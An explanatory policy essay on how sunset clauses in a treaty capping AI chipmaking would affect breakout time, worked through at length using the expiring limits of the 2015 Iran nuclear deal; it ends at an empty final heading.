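# Sunset clauses and breakout time in agreements to limit chipmaking

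## What a limit on chipmaking would do, and what happens when it ends

Some arms-control agreements restrict what a state may do with a dangerous technology, while others restrict how much of it the state can produce. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers mainly restricted production. It limited the centrifuges Iran could run to enrich uranium and the enriched uranium it could keep, and those limits were due to lapse after 10 to 15 years. Researchers who want governments to slow or stop the most dangerous kinds of AI development have proposed production limits for AI chips too.

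A capacity cap limits how much a state's declared factories, meaning those it has reported to a treaty's inspectors, can produce per month or year. A sunset clause ends a restriction on a date fixed in advance. An agreement with both would raise the question of how quickly a state could make a dangerous number of chips once the cap ended, and whether other states would have time to respond. No treaty caps chipmaking today, so nobody can answer this from experience. Governments use export controls to decide who may buy advanced chips and the machines that make them, but those controls do not limit how much the world's factories produce.

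### The supply chain for AI accelerators

An AI accelerator is a chip package built to train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or B200. Its processor comes from a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Engineers usually state a fab's capacity in wafer starts, the number of wafers it begins to process each month. The accelerator also contains high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit. In CoWoS, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's version, the processor and memory stacks lie side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, with far denser connections than ordinary packaging allows, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*.

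Very few companies can do any of this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic (processor) chips and dominates advanced packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Most AI chips come from a TSMC process that probably only two or three plants support, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary.

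The steps in chipmaking differ in how much of their output goes into AI. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. A limit on all advanced logic wafers would therefore mostly affect phones and other products, and a government that later dropped the limit could switch existing wafer production to AI chips without building anything. A limit on HBM or packaging would directly restrict AI chips. But the scarce step can change, so a cap on one step alone might soon apply to the wrong one. Epoch AI describes several phases of shortage, with packaging the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025.

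China has a separate and much smaller supply chain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes the Chinese chipmaker SMIC as stuck on an older 7-nanometre process because US and allied export controls keep better equipment out. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 accelerators in 2026, against roughly 6.89 million for the United States. The two governments would therefore negotiate a cap from very unequal capacities. Including Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, in an agreement would also be difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

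### Why limit production as well as use

Proposals for an AI agreement tend to focus on how chips are used. Inspectors would count the chips in data centres and check that nobody ran a forbidden training job on them, but they can do this only for chips they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail. They report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, and they could not rule out that a determined state might hide a facility with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. If monitors follow every new chip from the fab onward, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

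The narrow supply chain makes a limit on chipmaking easier to monitor. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend prioritising chip tracking over searches for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should keep chipmaking concentrated so that a restraint regime would have fewer facilities to monitor.

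None of this requires a cap, since monitors could track every chip and still let factories make as many as they liked. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, go further and outline a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in making new AI computing hardware. Their main argument is that rival states can easily check for themselves that no new cutting-edge chips are coming out, without having to judge what any computation was for. This argument is strongest for a complete stop, because a closed fab shows up in satellite images and electricity use. Barnett and colleagues give verified shutdown their top grade for technological readiness. A cap above zero would need fab inspections to enforce it, and they give those only a middle grade.

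The other argument for a cap, made by Scher and colleagues, is that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while the capacity to make chips can keep producing them for many. They worry that a country could join an agreement, build up a chip industry under its protection and then leave. Their draft would therefore let the treaty's governing council limit annual output, so that no party could accumulate enough spare capacity for a "rapid breakout".

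### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need, after deciding to abandon its limits, to produce an agreed dangerous quantity of something, called the threshold quantity. In the Iran deal, the threshold was enough uranium for one bomb, and the negotiators wanted to keep Iran at least 12 months away from it for more than a decade. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, an explainer on breakout calculations, stresses how much this measure leaves out. Iran would still have had to turn uranium gas into a metal core, assemble a weapon around it and fit it to a missile, which would have taken at least several more months. A state would also be unlikely to take such a risk for a single untested bomb.

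For chipmaking, the threshold quantity would be a stated number of AI accelerators, but governments have not agreed on one. As with uranium, a state would reach the threshold before it posed the danger, because it would still have to install the accelerators, power them and use them to train a model.

Writers on AI agreements often use "breakout time" more broadly. Scher and colleagues measure it from the moment a group sets out to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at every mental task, to the moment it succeeds. By that definition, the chips a state already owns matter as much as its fabs. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if governments had decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also lists dismantling chip production among possible ways to lengthen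 breakout time, but warns that it could be very short, even with limited computing power, once AI systems can automate AI research. A capacity cap directly affects breakout time in the narrower sense, the time needed to make a threshold number of new chips.

The purpose of a long breakout time is to give other states warning they can use. It should satisfy

breakout time > time to detect the breach + time to agree on a response + time for the response to work.

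Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors need two months to confirm a breach, governments need another four to agree on a response, and a cut-off of equipment and materials takes four more to have an effect. With a total response time of ten months, a breakout time of eight months would be too short, even if the inspectors did their job well. A breakout time of twelve months would leave two months to spare.

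If the inequality fails, the agreement may become unstable. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that an agreement resting on verification alone becomes dangerous if key states believe that a brief breach could win a decisive advantage before anyone reacted. They add that with nearly instant verification, the breach would have to produce that advantage within hours. Such verification would shorten the time needed to detect a breach, but not the time governments take to decide and act.

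*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the same problem for a pause in AI development, and its result is relevant to whether limiting the use of chips is enough. In its example, which uses illustrative inputs rather than estimates, both sides honour the pause but computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader if it cheated at the start. If it cheated two years into the pause, it would need only 5.74 months, even though the gap in AI capability had not changed, so there would be less time to respond. A cap on chip production would slow the growth in computing power as long as the cap held.

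### Which proposals include a cap

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight published proposals. Four set out the rules of an agreement: Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The other four, by Wasil and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, focus on verification. The table gives the comparison's entries on chip factories.

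| Proposal | Cap on chip production | Export controls on fab equipment | Fab inspections | Tracking of chip production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scher and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Miotti and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Aguirre | No | No | No | Yes |
| Wasil and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Harack and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
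| Baker and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scher and Thiergart | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Production caps are thus a minority idea even among people who want strict limits on AI, and one of the two "yes" entries, the draft by Scher and colleagues, makes the cap optional. The draft lets production continue under monitoring, and any limit is meant to leave room for replacing worn-out chips and for modest growth. Scher and colleagues considered closing the factories, which would lengthen breakout times, but decided that this was not clearly worth the loss of useful chips. Although the draft is marked "no" under fab inspections, it has an international body monitor production from fabrication through packaging to assembly.

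Outside those eight, the moratorium described by Barnett and colleagues is the most restrictive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", which would restrict exports of advanced AI chips to states that had not passed international safeguards but would not limit the total number of chips. Plan A is a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. It is mostly about monitoring computing power, but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that it includes a tradable cap on consumer chips, to be used if their production seemed likely to reach about twice the current level.

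### Four ways a limit can end

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, allows a treaty to end under its own terms or at any time if all the parties consent. Four endings matter for a cap on chipmaking: lawful withdrawal, open breach, replacement by a new agreement, and scheduled expiry.

A withdrawal clause lets one party leave an agreement, usually after a notice period. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date, but a party may leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice. If a treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, a state generally has no right to withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, identifies another ground for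 leaving, a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, and suggests that an outside state's sudden chance of overtaking the signatories might qualify. When a party gives formal notice, the others at least know that it plans to leave and how long they have to respond.

In an open breach, the state stays in the treaty but exceeds the cap. This strengthens the other parties' legal position. AALCO, an intergovernmental legal body of Asian and African states, reprints the rule that a material breach of a two-party treaty by one side entitles the other to end the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part. In practice, a state may also give another's breach as its reason for withdrawing. The United States cited Russian violations when it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which was of unlimited duration, in 2019.

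The least disruptive way for an agreement to end is for a new one to replace it. The convention includes an article on treaties that end because the parties conclude a later one (FCDO, 1980). The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade ended this way when the 1994 Marrakesh agreement took over its rules and created the World Trade Organization. A new chip agreement could likewise set new limits from the day the old ones stopped.

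Expiry under a sunset clause differs from both violation and withdrawal. Suppose a state has agreed to start no more than 10,000 AI-chip wafers a month until 31 December 2040. If it starts 30,000 in June 2040, inspectors report a violation, and the other parties can legally suspend their own commitments or impose penalties in response. If it gives 12 months' notice of withdrawal in 2038, they have a year to bargain or prepare. If it starts 30,000 in January 2041, the extra wafers yield the same chips and other governments may be just as alarmed, but the state has not violated the agreement and did not have to give notice.

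The other governments have known the end date from the beginning, so they cannot complain of surprise. They also keep any powers they had outside the treaty, such as refusing to sell lithography machines. But they no longer have an event, such as a treaty violation, that would justify a joint response and give them the easiest way to get reluctant allies to act together.

The expanding state can also use the known date. Finke says a fixed time limit is simple and trivially easy to verify, but warns that AI developers confident that an agreement would lapse could spend its last years preparing to expand. In the invented case, the state might put up buildings and order equipment in 2039 if the treaty's cap covered only wafers started and not the capacity to start them. It would then have legally finished much of the work of breaking out by January 2041. If the right to inspect ended on the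 same day as the cap, the other parties would also find it harder to learn how far the expansion had gone.

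## How the Iran deal's limits were timed to expire, and what that did to breakout time

The main nuclear limits in the 2015 Iran deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), were due to lapse in stages between 2024 and 2041, and a few commitments had no end date. Breakout time depended on several of those limits, so it would also have fallen in stages. According to The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal*, the United States withdrew in May 2018 and Iran began breaching its obligations in July 2019, before any of these limits were due to lapse. The estimates for later years therefore describe what Iran could have done while complying.

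### The work needed for one bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored the deal, defines a "significant quantity" of uranium as 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235, nominally enough for one bomb. In *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a guide from Harvard's Belfer Center, Samore (2015) converts this to about 28 kg of uranium metal enriched to 90 percent, or about 40 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. Samore calls the figure somewhat arbitrary, since Iran could in theory build a bomb with less.

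Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, and a centrifuge raises that share by spinning the gas. The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much enrichment a centrifuge does. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, puts the work for one significant quantity at about 5,000 SWU, starting from natural uranium. So, roughly,

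breakout time in years = SWU of work still to do ÷ SWU the centrifuges can do in a year.

A state can shorten breakout time by running more or better centrifuges, or by starting with uranium it has already partly enriched. According to Heinonen's figures, about 9,000 of Iran's first-generation IR-1 centrifuges, at 1 SWU a year each, would have needed six to seven months with natural uranium, but only three months with gas already enriched to 3.5 percent. Twice as many machines would have needed about three months with natural uranium and four to six weeks with the enriched gas. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* points out that getting from natural uranium to 3.5 percent takes longer than getting from 3.5 to 90 percent, which is why starting with enriched gas saves so much time.

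The JCPOA limited both Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. It allowed 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, which at about 1 SWU a year each would take 12 months to do the roughly 5,000 SWU needed for one bomb. The deal also cut Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium gas from more than seven tonnes to 300 kg, so Iran would still have to do most of the enrichment for a bomb. Before the deal, Iran's breakout time was two to three months, according to Samore.

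### Which limits ended when

The European External Action Service's *Annex I* contains the deal's detailed nuclear commitments. Their durations run from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, unless the annex specifies otherwise, so year 11 began in January 2026.

| End of | Date | What Iran had agreed to until then |
|---|---|---|
| Year 8 | January 2024 | Make no IR-6 or IR-8 centrifuges, its most advanced models |
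| Year 10 | January 2026 | Enrich with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, and keep no enriched uranium from advanced models |
| Year 15 | January 2031 | Hold no more than 300 kg of enriched gas, enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, enrich only at Natanz, make no uranium metal, and give inspectors daily access to Natanz |
| Year 20 | January 2036 | Let inspectors monitor centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows |
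| Year 25 | January 2041 | Let inspectors monitor all uranium ore concentrate |
| No end date | – | Do no work on specified parts of a bomb, such as computer models of nuclear explosions |

Some of the monitoring was set to outlast the limits on production. Rotor tubes are the spinning part of a centrifuge and bellows are the flexible joints in them, so an inspector who has counted every one can estimate well how many centrifuges a country could assemble, including in secret. The IAEA would have kept that count going for five years after the stockpile limit lapsed. But daily access to Natanz and continuous monitoring of stored centrifuges were both set to end at year 15, on the same day as the limits on stockpile size and enrichment level.

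Some commitments had no end date, including Iran's promise never to "seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. The Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access than ordinary safeguards, would also have continued for as long as Iran stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On plutonium, the other route to a bomb, Iran committed not to reprocess spent fuel for 15 years, but said only that it "does not intend to thereafter".

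### Iran's plan for years 8 to 13

The public text did not specify how fast enrichment could grow after year 10. The main agreement mentioned only "gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace". Annex I referred to a long-term enrichment plan that Iran would submit to the IAEA, and the parties kept that plan confidential. The Associated Press obtained a copy in July 2016, and CBS News carried its report. About two weeks later, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) reproduced the plan's provisions one by one.

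From the end of year 8, Iran could build up its manufacturing capacity and make up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges a year, but without the rotors they need to enrich uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security observes that this would still have let Iran open and test its production lines before it needed them. Halfway through year 9, Iran could also begin testing up to 30 centrifuges of each type. After year 10, it could make complete centrifuges at the same rate and store them at Natanz under continuous monitoring. Unlike the invented chip agreement, Iran's plan covered preparation, but it permitted some of it two years before the limit on operating centrifuges lapsed.

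Iran's enrichment capacity would start to grow in year 11, from the output of 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges. Iran would install between 2,500 and 3,500 second-generation machines (IR-2m, IR-4 or a mixture) by the end of year 13, at a "roughly linear rate", and retire the IR-1s as it went. The Associated Press dated the start of this growth to January 2027, a year later than a count from Implementation Day gives.

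The number of machines depended on how well they worked. If the IAEA measured an IR-4's output at 3.6 SWU a year or less, Iran could install 3,500 of them. At 5 SWU or more, it could install 2,500. Between those values the number fell in inverse proportion to output, and any IR-1s still running counted against the total. The two ends of the scale give almost the same capacity:

3,500 × 3.6 = 12,600 SWU a year

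2,500 × 5 = 12,500 SWU a year

The rule capped total output, expressed as a number of machines. In earlier tests in full cascades (linked groups of centrifuges), the IR-2m had produced about 3.7 SWU and the IR-4 about 3.8, which would have allowed some 3,300 to 3,400 machines. The parties would adjust the number every eight months to match the latest measurements.

The rule set the number of machines at 2,500 for any output of 5 SWU or more per machine, so machines that reached 6 SWU would have given Iran 15,000 SWU a year in total. The Institute for Science and International Security thought this gave Iran a reason to spin its rotors faster. The eight-month adjustment might have prevented the increase, since it worked "on a SWU equivalent basis", but the plan did not state which rule took precedence.

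From the middle of year 12, Iran could also run one full cascade of up to 150 IR-6s and one of up to 84 IR-8s. The plan ended after year 13. From then on there was apparently no limit on the number of IR-2m and IR-4 machines, although limits on making the IR-6 and IR-8 continued to year 15. The limit on capacity was therefore flat for ten years, rose for three and then mostly disappeared, two years before the stockpile limit expired.

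While the plan was secret, even specialists at the Arms Control Association wrote that its limits for years 11 to 13 would keep Iran's overall enrichment capacity the same, when they let it more than double. It was also unclear how firmly the plan bound Iran, which called it a voluntary commitment. The Institute for Science and International Security could not tell what the other parties could have done under the deal if Iran had moved faster than the plan allowed.

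### From 12 months to four

The institute estimated Iran's enrichment capacity at the end of year 13 by adding up the capacity of the centrifuges in the plan. It assumed the IR-6 and IR-8 would achieve 80 percent of their theoretical output, the ratio it had seen in second-generation centrifuges.

| Machines | Output each (SWU a year) | Total (SWU a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500–3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 | 3.6–5 | 12,500 |
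| 150 IR-6 | 6.5 | 975 |
| 84 IR-8 | 13 | 1,092 |
| All | | 14,567 |

The 5,060 IR-1s produced about 4,500 to 5,060 SWU a year, so capacity would have grown by a factor of 2.9 to 3.2. The institute rounded this to three and divided 12 months by three to get four months. Dividing Heinonen's 5,000 SWU by 14,567 SWU a year also gives about four months.

The result is only approximate, even though the total is given to five digits. The IR-8 had not yet enriched any uranium, so its 13 SWU was a guess from theory, and the IR-4's bellows was prone to cracking. The plan also describes expanding capacity "including the capacity of full-scale lead cascades", which could mean that the 12,500 already includes the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades. In that case, breakout time would have been nearer five months. If Iran had pushed its IR-4s to 6 SWU and kept 2,500 of them, it would have been about three and a half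 months. A year earlier, with less information, the institute had estimated six months. It also warned that simple scaling may make breakout look quicker than it would be.

The US State Department disputed that the change would be sudden, telling the Associated Press that breakout time would not "go off a cliff" or halve to six months by year 11. *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security* (Davenport, 2016) reports that the department's spokesman described the growth in capacity as "measured" and "incremental". If capacity rose from 5,060 to 14,567 SWU at the plan's linear rate, breakout time would have been about 7.4 months at the end of year 11, 5.3 at the end of year 12 and 4.2 at the end of year 13. So the State Department was right that it would not halve in the first year. But the first year would still have shortened the warning time by more than four and a half months, and the third year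 by little more than one, for the same amount of added capacity. The loss shrinks because breakout time is inversely proportional to capacity, so each new machine makes a bigger difference when a state has few.

Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz said the goal had always been a breakout time of at least one year for the first ten years of the deal, not all 15, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran deal add-on will relax nuclear restrictions after Year 10, report says*.

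Iran's breakout time may have been less than 12 months even in those ten years. The official figure assumed that about 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges, which Iran had to remove and store at Natanz, would stay in storage during a breakout. The Institute for Science and International Security thought Iran would probably reinstall them, and estimated that this would cut breakout time to seven months. That estimate is plausible, since a thousand machines at 3.7 SWU each would add about 3,700 SWU a year, enough to cut 12 months to about seven if installing them took no time. Inspectors would have noticed the machines leaving storage, but that would not have slowed Iran down much. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), written before the final deal, reports that analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security could not think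 of any way to disable Iran's centrifuges that would take more than six months to reverse.

The estimate also depended on how well the old machines performed. Heinonen and Henderson (2015), in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, report that Washington assumed an IR-1 produced 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, while Iran used a figure of 0.66. Remarks by the head of Iran's atomic agency implied as much as 1.3, which would have cut breakout time to seven or eight months. Heinonen and Henderson wanted the deal to cap total SWU from the start. The deal also left 1,044 IR-1s installed at a second site, Fordow, for work other than uranium enrichment. Iran Watch calculated in *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* that breakout would have taken ten months with all 6,104 installed machines running on natural uranium.

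### Why breakout time would have fallen twice

The Bipartisan Policy Center, which set out to check a remark by President Obama about years 13 to 15, arrived at much shorter times: about 10 weeks in year 13 and under 3 weeks by the end of year 16. It wrote before the plan leaked, and so had to guess how soon the advanced machines would start work. It assumed that Iran would use every IR-6 and IR-8 it could make from the end of year 8. Counting an IR-6 as five IR-1s and an IR-8 as 17, this comes to

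200 × 5 + 200 × 17 = 4,400 IR-1 equivalents a year.

After five years, with the original 5,060 centrifuges still running, Iran would have had about 27,000 IR-1 equivalents. That is a little over five times its starting capacity, and would have cut breakout time from a year to about ten weeks.

The leaked plan undercuts this. It let Iran run only 234 IR-6s and IR-8s by the end of year 13, with the rest in monitored storage, and most of the enrichment would have come from slower machines. Four months is therefore the better estimate of breakout time with the machines Iran had installed. The ten-week figure still has some use as a warning about the machines in storage. Samore estimated that by then Iran might have more than 1,000 of each advanced type available. If they worked as well as Iran hoped and it used them all, its capacity would have been at least as large as the Bipartisan Policy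 Center assumed, though installing them would have taken time.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's estimate for year 16 changed both the number of machines and the stock of enriched uranium. With the 300 kg limit gone, it assumed Iran would hold about 1,800 kg, enough to make one bomb without going back to natural uranium. Its benchmark was the interim deal of 2013, when Iran had about 9,000 IR-1s running, an ample stock and a breakout time of up to three months, or 13 weeks. By year 16 the extra machines would be equivalent to 35,200 IR-1s, bringing the total to about 40,000 with the original ones. Scaling down the 13 weeks in proportion gives a breakout time of just under three weeks. The same machines would have needed about six and a half weeks with a 300 kg stock, so the larger stock alone cuts the time by more than half.

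Breakout time would therefore fall twice. From January 2026, Iran could increase its annual enrichment capacity, but it still had to start from nearly natural uranium. From January 2031, it could also legally do much of the enrichment in advance and stockpile the result. In Heinonen's example, starting from enriched gas cut breakout time from six or seven months to three. As a rough estimate, if the same ratio applied to the capacity planned for year 13, the second fall would be from four months to about two, even with no new centrifuges.

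The second fall in breakout time would have taken some months to arrive, because Iran would first have had to make the extra stock. Albright (2015) estimates in his Senate testimony, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, that 5,000 IR-1s produce about 100 kg of low-enriched gas a month. At that rate, going from 300 to 1,800 kg takes 15 months, or five months with three times the capacity. The expansion permitted after year 10 would therefore also have shortened the wait after year 15.

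The State Department was partly right that the stockpile limit would keep breakout time from collapsing before year 15. The limit delayed the second fall in breakout time, though it could not prevent the first. The 300 kg limit also excluded some uranium that Iran had made into reactor fuel, and Albright worried that Iran would use this exception to build up material it could turn back into gas. He wanted the United States to refuse nearly all requests for such exceptions.

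Beyond year 15, the estimates depend mostly on what Iran would have chosen to build. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that Iran intended to reach 100,000 SWU a year. A plant that size would do 5,000 SWU of work in about 18 days, even from natural uranium. The 3.67 percent limit on enrichment would also have lapsed by then, so Iran could have started from more highly enriched material and finished sooner. Albright told the Senate that breakout could shrink to "just days". Samore's contributors, who also did not have the plan, disagreed even about year 15, when some expected breakout to take a few months and others a few weeks.

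| Estimate | Point in the schedule | Capacity | Enriched stock | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Years 1–10 | 5,060 IR-1s | 300 kg | 12 months |
| Institute for Science and International Security | Years 1–10, stored machines reinstalled | 5,060 IR-1s and about 1,000 IR-2ms | 300 kg | 7 months |
| Institute for Science and International Security | End of year 13 | 14,567 SWU a year | 300 kg | 4 months |
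| Bipartisan Policy Center | Year 13 | About 27,000 IR-1 equivalents | 300 kg | About 10 weeks |
| Bipartisan Policy Center | End of year 16 | At least 35,200 IR-1 equivalents | About 1,800 kg | Under 3 weeks |
| Albright | After year 15 | No limit | No limit | Possibly days |

### From enough uranium to a weapon

All these times are months shorter than the time needed to make a usable weapon, and a state that wanted several bombs would have needed several times the material. The Arms Control Association adds that countries usually test their designs, especially small ones that fit on missiles, and that outsiders would very probably have detected an Iranian test. Iran had also never produced weapons-grade uranium, and Samore doubted that it could confidently predict its own breakout time, because it might run into unforeseen technical problems.

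The breakout calculations cover only declared sites, but US intelligence agencies thought Iran would more likely use secret ones if it decided to build a bomb. Samore thought Iran was unlikely to try openly at Natanz at any point in the 15 years, because inspectors would see it quickly and the plant was exposed to attack.

The figures also leave out the time needed to detect a breach, which matters more as breakout gets shorter. If Iran didn't hide the breach, Heinonen thought inspectors would notice within two weeks at worst, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to act. If Iran did hide it, inspectors would have to rely on samples of dust and other traces. The first results would take at least two months, and confirming them would take at least one more. If detection takes three months, a breakout time of 12 months leaves nine to respond, and the four months estimated for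 the end of year 13 leaves one. With a breakout time of ten weeks, Iran would have enough uranium for a bomb before the laboratory had finished.

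## The argument over the Iran deal's expiry dates, and what happened

Opponents of the 2015 deal argued that its expiry dates were a problem even if Iran kept every promise. A patient Iranian government could run its 5,060 old centrifuges for ten years, collect the sanctions relief and develop better machines within the research limits. It could then expand enrichment on the deal's schedule and, from 2031, build up a large stock of enriched uranium. It would break no rule until it decided to make a bomb, and by then it might need only weeks or days to enrich the uranium for it.

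In *Parsing the Iran Deal*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis that took no side on whether the deal was good, Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues (2015) listed among the deal's risks what Iran could do after the restrictions ended. Iran would have the same rights as any other member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons, but with capabilities it had improved while the deal was in force. It could enrich uranium to any level, at any site, with any technology. The deal's preface set the expectation that Iran's programme would match its "practical needs", which might have ruled out a huge enrichment plant with few reactors to supply, but Perkovich and colleagues found it unclear how anyone would assess or enforce this.

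The other governments' leverage would have weakened over the same years. They were to lift sanctions in three phases, the last after ten years. Perkovich and colleagues warned that renewed trade would give other countries a commercial reason not to reimpose sanctions, and that a richer Iran would suffer less if they did. The power to restore UN sanctions automatically was due to lapse on 18 October 2025, three months before Iran could begin to expand its enrichment capacity.

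### Obama's two estimates

President Obama gave the critics their best quotation in an April 2015 interview, transcribed in Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework* (2015). Asked what would happen to Iran's uranium when the deal expired, he said advanced centrifuges were a "more relevant fear", because in years 13 to 15 "the breakout times would have shrunk almost down to zero". The State Department said he had misspoken. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said the remark was unfortunately true.

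NPR asked Obama the question again in August, as Michigan Public's *Obama: Iran Will Face Longer 'Breakout Time,' Though Not Indefinitely* reports. This time he said that after 15 years breakout time would shrink to "roughly where it is now". When the interviewer suggested this was close to zero, Obama called it "a matter of months".

Iran's enrichment plan, which leaked a year later, supports the August answer for year 13, when breakout time would have been about four months. The April answer better fits the years after 2031, when Iran could also have held as much enriched gas as it wanted. In both interviews, Obama overstated how long the deal would keep Iran a year away from a bomb's worth of uranium. He spoke of up to 15 years, but the limits would have done that for ten at most.

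### What a delay was worth

Obama mainly defended the deal by comparing it with having no deal. Iran was already two to three months from having enough uranium for a bomb, so rejecting the deal meant immediately accepting roughly what critics feared would happen in 15 years. He argued that the deal was better whether or not Iran's government became friendlier. If it did not, a future president would know far more about the nuclear programme and still have every option Obama had.

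The comparison holds for most of the 15 years, since even at the end of year 13 breakout time would have been no shorter than in 2015. It looks weaker after 2031, because the plant Iran intended to build could have enriched enough uranium for a bomb in under three weeks. But Iran would probably have expanded its enrichment without a deal too, so the fair comparison for 2031 is with what it would have built by then under no limits, which nobody can know. Its conduct after it began breaching the deal in 2019 gives some idea. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, put Iran's breakout time at probably one or two weeks. This favours Obama's argument, although Iran was responding to renewed US sanctions and might have moved more slowly without them.

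Obama described Netanyahu's alternative as applying more pressure to get a better deal, and he doubted it would work. The United States has since tried sanctions and then war. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) calls the return to talks in 2026 a tacit admission that neither could make Iran give up what it sees as its nuclear rights. The association thinks well of the 2015 deal, so its judgement is not neutral. But it fits what the United States asked for in 2026, a longer and stricter limit that would still have had an end date.

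Obama's claim that a future president's options would be "undiminished" is harder to defend. That president would have had the same military forces but less time to decide whether to use them. By the end of year 13, a hidden breach might have left only a month to respond. And if Iran had expanded its nuclear program lawfully after the limits lapsed, the president could not have cited a breach to help persuade other governments to act.

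The deal's defenders also pointed to commitments that would not expire. Perkovich and colleagues thought Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons was in one respect stronger than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because a state can withdraw from the treaty and then, in principle, build a bomb. Unlike the treaty, the deal also banned specific work on bomb design. These promises would have kept a legal basis for a joint response if inspectors caught Iran working on a weapon. But they would not have lengthened breakout time, because they did not limit how many centrifuges Iran could run.

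Permanent inspections would have helped more, but Iran's commitment to them was weaker than it sounded. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol voluntarily and to seek ratification after eight years. Perkovich and colleagues pointed out that the deal never explicitly required Iran to bring the protocol into force, and warned that the protocol might not be in force when the deal ended.

Another argument for buying time was that the parties could use it to negotiate a successor. The deal had opened a channel between the United States and Iran after 37 years, and Obama agreed that Iranian businesses with foreign customers would not want sanctions back. But an expiry date favours whichever side wants the limits to end. Iran only had to wait, so the other parties would probably have had to offer concessions for each extra year, after giving up much of their leverage.

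One early test of this was the UN embargo on selling conventional arms to Iran, which was due to end after five years, in October 2020. The United States, which had left the deal by then, asked the Security Council to extend the embargo. Only one other member voted in favour, and the embargo lapsed on schedule. The United States might have won more support if it had stayed in the deal, but Russia and China both voted against the extension and could still have vetoed it.

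Delaying a weapons program can still be worthwhile if governments keep doing it. ABS News Service's *US Iran Negotiations Pivot on Length of Nuclear Suspension* (2026) describes decades of American efforts to delay Iran through sabotage, sanctions and agreements. Iran has now gone longer without building a bomb than North Korea, India, Pakistan or Israel did. This comparison doesn't show how much any one measure contributed to the delay, and Iran may not have wanted a finished weapon for much of the period.

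### How the limits actually ended

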